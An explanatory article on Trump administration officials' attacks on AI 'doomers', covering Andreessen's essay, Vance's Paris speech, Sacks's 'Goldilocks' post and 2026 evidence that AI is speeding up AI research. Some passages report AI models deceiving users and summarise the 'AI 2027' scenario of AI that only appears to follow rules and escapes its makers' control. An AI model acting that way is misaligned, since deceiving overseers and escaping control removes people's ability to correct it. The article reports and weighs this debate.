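# "Doomer" and "fear-mongering" in the Trump administration's AI policy

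## Who were the officials, and what did "doomer" mean?

In 2025 senior officials in Donald Trump's second administration called people who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) "doomers" and accused them of fear-mongering, and sometimes of fronting for large AI companies that stood to gain from regulation. Over the same months the administration withdrew federal AI rules and worked against state ones. The officials argued that the United States was in a race with China and could lose it because of exaggerated fears. Their critics, including winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, answered that the danger is real. The argument shifted in 2026, when a new AI model alarmed parts of the same government.

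Four officials are central to the dispute: Vice President JD Vance, David Sacks, Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan. All four had worked in technology investing before taking office. Three had ties to Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal.

### The four officials

Sacks knew Thiel from Stanford and became PayPal's first head of products, then its chief operating officer. He later invested early in Facebook, Uber, SpaceX and Palantir, co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and became a host of the technology podcast *All-In*. He was late to support Trump. The journalist George Packer, a critic of Sacks, told Terry Gross in the May 2026 Fresh Air interview *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* that Sacks had called the events of January 6, 2021 an insurrection and at first backed Ron DeSantis for the 2024 nomination.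 In June 2024, Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that raised about $12 million.

The Biden administration enforced antitrust and money-laundering law more strictly than the technology industry was used to, and it wanted AI companies to test their products for safety and share the results. Packer argued that technology investors more broadly moved to the right because they had long had a free hand and resented this, along with pressure from their own younger, more progressive staff.

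Trump named Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" on December 5, 2024. The post was new, according to Lai and Lowenkron in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). Sacks held it as a special government employee, a part-time status limited to 130 days a year. Official documents, such as a January 2025 order in the Federal Register (2025), use the title Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Sacks stayed on at Craft Ventures, according to Nover in *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*, and his opponents regularly complained about his investments.

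Sacks left the post on March 26, 2026. Reuters reported that he told Bloomberg Television his time as a special government employee had run out. Whether he had reached the 130-day limit much earlier is disputed. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group hostile to Sacks, counted 165 business days in the job when lawmakers opened an inquiry into the limit, and another 127 before he left. But Sacks had not served his days consecutively, as Mitchell noted in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), and special government employees keep their own tally, so counting business days does not show whether he exceeded the limit. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump had said in 2024 that Sacks would lead.

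Vance is the most senior of the four. He worked for Thiel and was an investor before Ohio elected him to the Senate. Packer writes that Sacks played an important part in bringing Vance into Trump's inner circle. Vance attended the June 2024 fundraiser.

Kratsios had the longest record in government. In a questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, he listed several years at Thiel's investment firms, ending as chief of staff of Thiel Capital. He then spent Trump's first term in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he became chief technology officer of the United States in 2019, and was for a time the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. Between the two Trump administrations, he was a managing director of Scale AI, a company that labels the data on which developers train AI models. In Trump's second term he became director of the White House science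 office, a post he still held in July 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

Krishnan came to AI policy from product management. Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024) traces his path from India to Microsoft in 2007, then to Snap, Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter, and later to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he became a general partner. He opened the firm's London office and, according to his Milken Institute biography, focused there on "investing in AI and crypto". Trump named him senior policy adviser on AI on December 22, 2024. The appointment caused an uproar among Trump's own supporters. Their objections, some openly racist, were about immigration and had little to do with AI.

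### What the word covers

"Doomer" is older than the quarrel over AI, and its earlier uses all suggest resignation. In the 2000s, members of internet forums about the end of cheap oil used it for people who expected society to collapse. Around 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon Doomer, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. Commentators soon applied the word to people who thought it was too late to prevent climate change.

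In debates about AI, a doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction. People given the label tend to campaign hard for action to address that danger, and many are optimistic about technology in general. The label is mostly hostile, though some people who work on AI risk in Berkeley use it among themselves as shorthand. Doomers would more often call themselves advocates of AI safety, according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a December 2025 post in the newsletter Obsolete that includes the opening of a set of interviews for *MIT Technology Review*. Their central concern is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They commonly expect this risk to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better.

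They disagree widely about how likely this is, which the label obscures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley think extinction is probable if companies carry on as they are, and they want governments to stop them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and opponents have quoted the remark ever since.

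Far more of the people called doomers think only that extinction is plausible enough to guard against. They want testing, disclosure and some legal duty of care. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* includes interviews with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said there that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Toner similarly said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, many people should already be working on the problem. The heads of several leading AI companies signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so a loose enough definition of "doomer" would include them too.

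Worries about jobs, biased software or false information are different from the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Researchers associated with the label "AI ethics" also want regulation, but they tend to think the speed of AI progress is overstated, and many dismiss AGI as science fiction or a distraction from current harms. Some are among the fiercest critics of people who fear extinction. People who worry about jobs may believe that AI is very capable but never have thought about extinction.

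These differences affect what evidence would rebut each claim. Evidence that AGI is further off than some forecasters thought would undermine a prediction of an early date, but it would do little to weaken Russell's argument and would be irrelevant to a complaint about discrimination in hiring software. Obsolete quotes Sacks as declaring that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", but to judge that claim, readers need to know which narratives he meant.

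Two other labels, "effective altruist" and "accelerationist," come up constantly in the dispute. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Even *Elon Musk's Artificial God*, a hostile essay in Liberal Currents, gives the movement's typical recommendation as mosquito nets, a cheap way to prevent malaria. Some of the movement's donors also pay for work on AI risk, so opponents often treat "effective altruist" and "doomer" as the same thing. An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible with few rules. People apply that label, too, more often to others than to themselves.

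### Andreessen's essay

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the firm's website. The essay contained most of the arguments the officials would later make. Andreessen had a political audience in mind, and told an interviewer he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023).

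Andreessen first rejects the claim that AI might decide to kill people, calling it a category error. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, but AI has no wants because it is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He then asks those who disagree what observation would prove them wrong, and says their only answer is that nobody can rule out catastrophe.

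Andreessen then turns to motives, borrowing a scheme that economists drew from Prohibition. "Baptists" campaign for a rule out of conviction, while "bootleggers" make money from the resulting regulation (SiliconANGLE, 2023). His example is the banking reform that followed the 2008 crisis. The public wanted it to shrink the biggest banks, but he says it left them bigger. He expects AI rules to end the same way, in regulatory capture, where regulation serves the firms it covers. He also counts professional AI safety researchers as bootleggers because, he says, they are "paid to be doomers", and he likens the wider movement to an apocalyptic cult.

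He uses the word very broadly. He calls extinction "the first and original AI doomer risk", but he also calls people who object to hateful or false output "this kind of doomer" and writes of "automation-kills-jobs doomers". He rejects all of their fears, along with the fear of rising inequality. He does accept that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse AI, and he would respond with existing criminal law and AI built for defense. He thinks the greatest risk is that China achieves dominance in AI and the United States does not. He closes with a tribute to engineers who work against "a wall of fear-mongering and doomerism".

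The argument about toasters is the weakest part. Researchers who fear losing control of AI worry that a system trained to pursue a goal may do so by means its makers never intended, which doesn't require it to be alive or feel anything. The demand for a testable hypothesis is stronger, because no experiment short of the disaster could settle whether AI will cause extinction. But researchers can and do test parts of the story, such as whether a model deceives the people overseeing it. The argument about motives applies equally to Andreessen, whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies and may profit from a lack of rules just as an incumbent profits from having them. He grants that attacking people's motives is not enough and that a moral panic can form around a legitimate concern.

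He also confuses the terms, writing that "AI alignment" is used by people concerned with social harms such as hate speech, when researchers worried about loss of control had been using it for their own work for years. This confusion makes it easy to present a test for bioweapons knowledge and a rule about offensive speech as parts of one campaign.

Personal ties connected the essay to the government. Krishnan was a partner at a16z when Andreessen published it. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Krishnan spent time in the takeover "war room" with friends of Musk, including Sacks, according to Axios. In March 2026, Andreessen got a seat on the science council that Sacks and Kratsios chair. These ties don't prove that any official learned the word "doomer" from Andreessen, since it was common on Twitter. But men who had worked and invested alongside one another for years arrived in Washington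 with much the same account of who was spreading fear about AI, and why.

### What the administration inherited

The rules they inherited were fairly light. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. They had to report their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws. The reporting provisions did not require companies to get a license or hold a model back.

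Biden's order applied to "dual-use foundation models", roughly what the industry calls frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The definition covers models that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or escaping human control through deception. Since nobody could measure such dangers exactly, the order set a provisional compute threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. Running at its full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold for general models.

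Biden's order also committed the government to fighting discrimination by AI, protecting workers from harmful disruption and giving labor unions a say. This breadth won the order a wide range of supporters, because people who feared extinction, losing their jobs or biased hiring systems could each find a passage that addressed their concern. It also let opponents treat the whole order as a single project, much as Andreessen had done with the word "doomer" a few months before. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

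The AI Safety Institute also outlasted the order, at least for a while. The Commerce Department had set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test advanced models and write guidance. It relied on companies' cooperation and could not block a release. The Trump administration kept it and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The United States had joined a series of international summits on AI safety. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, and the new administration sent Vance.

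## What did Vance say about AI safety in Paris?

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on February 11, 2025, the second day of France's AI Action Summit. It was his first major policy speech as vice president, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. He told an audience of heads of government and technology executives that the United States would not hold AI back out of caution, and that they should not either. Neither "doomer" nor "fear-mongering" appears in the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

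### The argument of the speech

Vance made four points. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner other countries chose. Excessive regulation, Vance said, "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". American AI would stay free of ideological bias and not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship". Finally, the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path".

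Vance's point about regulation supports his other three. He credited the American lead to an "open regulatory environment" in which companies could experiment and invest. He cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, probably more than half of it in the United States. That estimate doesn't show that regulation is the reason, and he had just listed other American advantages, such as chip design, that could also explain the spending.

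He then connected light regulation to free speech. He feared that a few "massive players" would dominate AI and use it to censor people or control their thoughts, and he thought heavy rules would help such companies by burdening start-ups. As examples of bias, he cited image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women.

On jobs, Vance argued that AI depends on power plants, factories and people who work with their hands, and that it would raise wages by making workers more productive. He thought industry leaders who talked about replacing workers had missed the point. "It will never replace human beings," he said, but he gave little evidence for this forecast. He said that AI's most immediate uses almost all supplemented human work, which may have been true in early 2025 but does not rule out replacement later.

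Vance made no forecast about catastrophe. He did not mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons, so he neither accepted nor rejected the arguments of people called doomers.

Vance also acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". Near the end of the speech, he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but are tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones, and that the same is true of AI.

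Comparing AI to a sword works for theft, censorship and terrorism, where the danger depends on who uses the AI. It works less well for loss of control, because AI might pursue a goal its owner never intended, which a sword cannot do. Andreessen made a similar assumption about human control in 2023, when he wrote that AI is code that people own and control.

### What he said about safety

Early in the speech, Vance noted that "AI safety" had been the title of the conference a couple of years before. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said. He thought conferences on new technology tended to be too self-conscious and risk-averse.

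His French hosts had already moved a long way in that direction. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that they had dropped "safety" from the summit's name in favor of "action". Britain had limited its summit to 100 people, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries and announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul had produced them, but none presented one in Paris. A week before the summit, Bengio and about a hundred other experts had published the first International AI Safety Report, but AI safety came up mainly at side events. Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

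An Associated Press story in The Journal nonetheless described Vance's remarks as a sharp contrast with the summit, which had largely been about disinformation and using AI in the public interest. Both accounts can be right, because Vance and President Emmanuel Macron both wanted to talk less about danger and more about investment but disagreed about regulation.

The line that drew the most attention, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," came in a passage about energy. Vance had just complained that allied countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. He then said the AI future would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. The Journal's story ended the quotation at the word "building", which makes a sentence about electricity and manufacturing sound like a call to build AI whatever the risk.

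"Hand-wringing" is still a contemptuous term. It suggests people who fret and do nothing, whereas most safety proposals called for action, such as testing a model before release or guarding it against theft. A country can build a power plant and test a model in the same year, unless testing takes enough time or money to slow the building down, and Vance offered no evidence that it did.

Later in the speech, Vance said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He named no company, but said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Andreessen had made the same argument about regulatory capture when he used the term "bootleggers" for people who would profit from AI regulation.

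This is sound advice, because legislators should ask who gains from any rule. But a rule can help a large company and the public at once, so the answer doesn't settle whether the rule is good. Lawmakers can also write rules that spare small developers. Biden's reporting requirements for general models, for instance, applied only above a compute threshold that few companies could afford to reach.

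The large AI companies in Paris also disagreed about regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety plans. People still dispute whether this requirement would also have helped Anthropic's business.

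Vance went straight from incumbents seeking safety regulation to image generators that depicted George Washington as Black. Like Andreessen's essay, he confused preventing catastrophe with policing speech. A government could require tests for dangerous capabilities and still object to a setting that makes pictures more diverse.

At the end, Vance said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". But "focus matters", he said, and the focus now had to be on opportunity. He did not say which concerns remained or who in the government would deal with them, and he did not mention the government's own AI Safety Institute.

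### The declaration and the European reply

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. By CSIS's count, 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, including China but not the United States or Britain. The signatories pledged to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", to widen access to it in poorer countries, and to protect human rights and gender equality. They promised little in practice beyond a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and more attention to its environmental impact.

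The American refusal to sign the declaration is poor evidence of what the administration thought about catastrophic risk, because the reported objections had little to do with whether AI could escape human control. CSIS says the Americans reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Britain refused to sign for almost the opposite reason. Its government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied it was following Washington, and a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the original reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute,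 a British research body, told the BBC he found it hard to see what exactly the government disagreed with. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had urged countries not to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious. A country could therefore refuse to sign because the declaration did too little about safety, as well as because it did too much about other things.

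Macron defended regulation at the summit, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke directly after Vance, who did not stay to listen. She said that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", but she also promised to cut red tape and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a French officer who commands NATO's modernization work, warned that "we will lose control of everything" unless people eventually work out how to keep AI in check.

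Vance's complaints about Europe mostly concerned the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. He said the GDPR imposed endless legal costs on small firms and had led some to block European users. He never named the AI Act, the European law written specifically for AI, which had taken effect the previous August.

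### Critics and supporters

Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement Anthropic published. He did not mention Vance. He expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted three subjects at the top of the next summit's agenda.

Amodei raised three issues. The first was keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, including by controlling the chip supply, and he and Vance largely agreed on this. The second was economic disruption. Vance had said that AI would never replace people, but Amodei thought it could bring the largest change to the world's labor market in history. The third was security, including terrorists using AI to make weapons and AI systems acting on their own. He wrote that Anthropic's research had shown models deceiving their users. He welcomed the safety plans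 companies had adopted voluntarily, but wanted governments to enforce transparency about these plans and help outside evaluators measure the risks.

Anthropic sells AI and is one of the companies whose motives Vance had told governments to examine. That is a reason to check its research but not to ignore it. Bengio's report had independently raised the risk of losing control of AI.

Amodei was less diplomatic on the podcast *Hard Fork*. He said that people would look back at the conference in 2026 and 2027 and that "some people are going to look like fools" (quoted in Reece, 2025). By April 2026, a new model had alarmed Vance.

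American free-market and business groups were delighted with the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the same day, praised him for rejecting European-style precautionary regulation. It argued that heavy rules would weaken Western companies and leave autocratic governments to fill the gap. It also used much of the language Vance had avoided. It called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based", accused "anti-innovation interest groups" of using earlier summits to try to slow AI, and quoted a description in *Wired* of the British summit as a "doom-obsessed mess". The press used such words too. Deseret News, citing Politico, called Geoffrey Hinton an AI "doomer" in its report on the Paris summit.

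"Fear-based" is a partial description of Biden's policy at best, since his order left companies free to train and release their models.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Richards (2025) called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and then turned to state AI laws, which Vance had not mentioned in Paris. Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering what Richards described as "EU-style" AI rules, and he wanted Congress to adopt a single national strategy instead.

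### Vance's earlier remarks

Vance had made the same argument about incumbents as a senator, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI on July 11, 2024, four days before Trump chose him as his running mate. He said that chief executives of large technology companies often come to Congress to describe "the terrible safety dangers of this new technology" and ask for quick regulation (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-732*). He worried that rules written under such pressure would favor those companies over consumers.

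The witness Vance was questioning, Morgan Reed, who represented small app developers, agreed and said that any company with a large compliance department would behave that way. Later in the hearing, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript, Reed said that if the government licensed large language models, the licenses would tend to go to companies worth trillions of dollars. But he shared Vance's dislike of regulation more than his suspicion of big companies. His association's written testimony rejected the idea that a handful of firms dominated AI, and it opposed stopping cloud giants such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google from expanding further into the business.

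Vance said more about safety in 2024 than he did in Paris. He opened in 2024 by saying "I fully admit that there are a number of issues I worry about", and described predators using convincing chatbots to reach children. He called this a "legitimate concern", then warned that it might justify too much regulation. In Paris, he acknowledged safety concerns in general in only one sentence, at the end, although he again mentioned protecting children from online predators. He did not discuss extinction or an AI that escapes human control on either occasion, so his worries in 2024 do not show that he once shared the doomers' fears and later dropped them.

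He also saw some value in state legislation at that hearing. He asked which states had handled data privacy well, and said states sometimes do something smart and sometimes something "very stupid". Congress could learn from both, he said, before imposing a national system. The Chamber wanted Congress to act first on AI.

In these statements, Vance argued only that other things mattered more than safety, chiefly growth and the American lead. He did not repeat Andreessen's argument that AI could not decide to kill anyone. But he gave safety such low priority in Paris that he offered no policy on it, though he promised that the administration would act against the theft of American technology.

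This ranking makes sense if a country can build quickly now and deal with safety later. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who co-wrote a forecast called "AI 2027", thinks the country may not get that chance. In May 2025, he described the forecast to the *New York Times* columnist Douthat (2025) in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. In the scenario, AI takes over software engineering in early 2027 and then AI research itself. Within perhaps another year, it surpasses the best humans at everything. Its makers cannot reliably tell whether it is following their rules or only appearing to. The government removes regulations to speed up development because China is close behind.

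Kokotajlo accepts much of the case for racing. If one country deployed such systems across its economy and armed forces while another did not deploy its own, he expects the first would dominate within about a year. But in the scenario, the American system, the Chinese one or both end up pursuing goals that nobody chose, so the country that wins the race may not control what it has built. Kokotajlo stressed that the scenario was a forecast and not a recommendation, and he had already moved his own best guess back to 2028. He objects that racing leaves too little time to find out whether the systems can be trusted, and this objection would hold even if the forecast were off by a year or two.

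## What did David Sacks say the doomers got wrong, and was he right?

David Sacks directly attacked forecasts like Kokotajlo's, which Vance had not mentioned in Paris. In August 2025, Sacks said the doomers' predictions had failed, because no AI had improved itself so fast that it left all its rivals behind. No AI had done so by December 2026 either. But the best-known forecast of such rapid self-improvement placed it in 2027, and by late 2026 AI was already speeding up research at some of the companies that build it.

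### What Sacks and Kratsios said about fear

In posts on X in June 2025, Sacks called warnings of job losses an "influence operation" on behalf of global AI governance. Even if he was right about the motives behind the warnings, they could still be accurate. He went further in the autumn, attacking Anthropic in October and, in November, blaming public distrust of AI on what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors, as Fortune (2025) reported.

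By January 2026, Sacks was focusing on China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that he feared a "fit of pessimism" in the West. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reported that Sacks called this a "self-inflicted injury". His examples were Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a halt to data center construction and the prospect of 1,200 different state AI laws. With that many laws, he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race." He also cited a survey published by Stanford in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm.

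The survey shows that Americans are more pessimistic about AI than the Chinese are. Sacks's argument that this pessimism leads to losing a race also assumes that pessimistic voters will bring about restrictive laws and that those laws will slow the companies down. Both could happen, but the survey is not evidence for either. It also asked about benefits and harms in general, so the 61% who did not give the optimistic answer include people worried about their jobs or their children, and people with no firm opinion.

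On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration's AI Action Plan had objected in July that such efforts often favor burdensome rules and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an admiring article, called the tone of the speech "respectful but firm".

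None of those reasons depends on how dangerous AI is, so a person could believe AI might kill everyone and still not trust the United Nations to prevent it.

Kratsios did connect the two subjects in New Delhi in February 2026, at the summit after the one in Paris. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he complained that too many international forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" held back competition, entrenched incumbents and kept developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, a source of abundance that he thought the world had abandoned for decades.

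The nuclear comparison helps his case, because countries that gave up reactors often burned more coal instead. But much of the fear of nuclear power followed accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, so an industry that wants to avoid the same fate has a strong reason to prevent its first disaster. Kratsios came close to accepting this when he named lack of trust as one of two main limits on AI adoption in America and said that policies to protect the public were necessary to earn that trust. He also announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, partly to give the public confidence in them.

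In the same speech, he said American AI services were more capable and cost-effective than their competitors for nearly every application. A month earlier, Sacks had worried that pessimism would make America lose the AI race. American companies could still lose their lead, but public pessimism had evidently not stopped them from building it.

### "A Best Case Scenario for AI?"

Sacks gave his fullest argument in an X post titled "A Best Case Scenario for AI?" on August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model. The post began, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He said those narratives were based on a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and soon become a godlike superintelligence.

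In that scenario, an AI becomes better than people at designing AI systems. It then designs a better version of itself, which designs the next one sooner. A company that reached this point a few months before its competitors might soon have systems that were years ahead of theirs. Serious people had held the view Sacks was attacking. The mathematician I. J. Good described this self-improvement loop in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considered whether a single project could use it to gain control of the world.

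Sacks thought the evidence contradicted the doomers' prediction of a rapid take-off. He said the leading models were getting similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Companies also kept overtaking each other with new versions, which he said should be impossible once one of them had achieved a rapid take-off. And models were becoming more specialized, some better at coding and others at mathematics, whereas the doomers had predicted that one model would become all-knowing. "Oppenheimer has left the building," he said, describing the progress as strong but ordinary engineering.

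Sacks called the result "Goldilocks". He said five American companies were competing at the frontier, so no single one held all the power. He did not name the five, and *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) listed eight candidates. Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, he said, and start-ups would build specialized products on top of the general models. People would still have to repeatedly supply context, write prompts and check output before a business got anything useful, so he called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

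Sacks hedged more than his opening line suggests. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. He also feared a different dystopia, in which companies and the state join forces to censor people. Vance had expressed a similar fear in Paris. Sacks thought competition between several strong companies made this outcome less likely.

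The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post on his blog under the title *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen liked GPT-5, but he thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian", and he found the replies to Sacks on X unconvincing. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) was more cautious about the competition Sacks praised, because early leaders in technology have often lost to companies founded later, as the first search engines lost to Google.

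GPT-5, a good but unspectacular model, was strong evidence against any prediction that the models of summer 2025 would start improving themselves out of control. But "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published four months before Sacks's post, did not predict a take-off until 2027, so an ordinary August in 2025 fitted its forecast too. Clustering and leapfrogging did not contradict the forecast either, since China stays close behind in the scenario. Sacks had good evidence against a runaway leader in 2025, but he presented it as a refutation of the whole idea.

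### Has AI begun to improve itself?

The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, one of the parties to this dispute. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 people and studied employee surveys, records of computing power and staffing, and test results for released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

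The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers also cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

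Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, judged from the published version that the company had already crossed it. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

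These findings changed the minds of the people Sacks had declared wrong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, calculated that AI's speedup of Anthropic's progress was about five months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027". They also forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather keep its automated researchers than employ the best human ones. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. By November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

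Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its progress within about six weeks. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It added that parts of the work were being automated but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

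The two statements conflict less than they seem to, and neither describes a rapid take-off. "Recursive self-improvement" can mean any AI that helps scientists design, train or debug its successor, and an AI can do much of that work without speeding up overall progress if the slowest step lies elsewhere. The statements were also made in different settings. A company that reports acceleration in a safety report could be obliged to take precautions, whereas reporting it in an interview about new products is good publicity.

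Others saw little sign of one. David Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) and answered no, based on early evidence from a new test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made the broadest case against the forecasters. He compared extrapolations of their charts with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. One extrapolation implied that in September 2026 the best models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person nearly 27 hours. Naam's ratios put the real figure at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He argues that benchmarks favor well-defined tasks that a computer can grade, while real research is messy.

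Naam's work and "AI 2027" came out within two weeks of each other and largely covered different companies. Naam had little data from Anthropic and criticized the company for releasing so little. Critics suggested to him that Anthropic might be far ahead, and that some tasks in the company data might have been impossible. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by publishing what METR saw.

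Sacks is still right that no company has left every rival far behind. Doubling the pace at one company isn't enough to do that unless the gains keep compounding. But he also wrote that "we are seeing the opposite" of a model that uses its intelligence to self-improve. That was a fair description in August 2025 but no longer was by November 2026, at least at Anthropic, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year.

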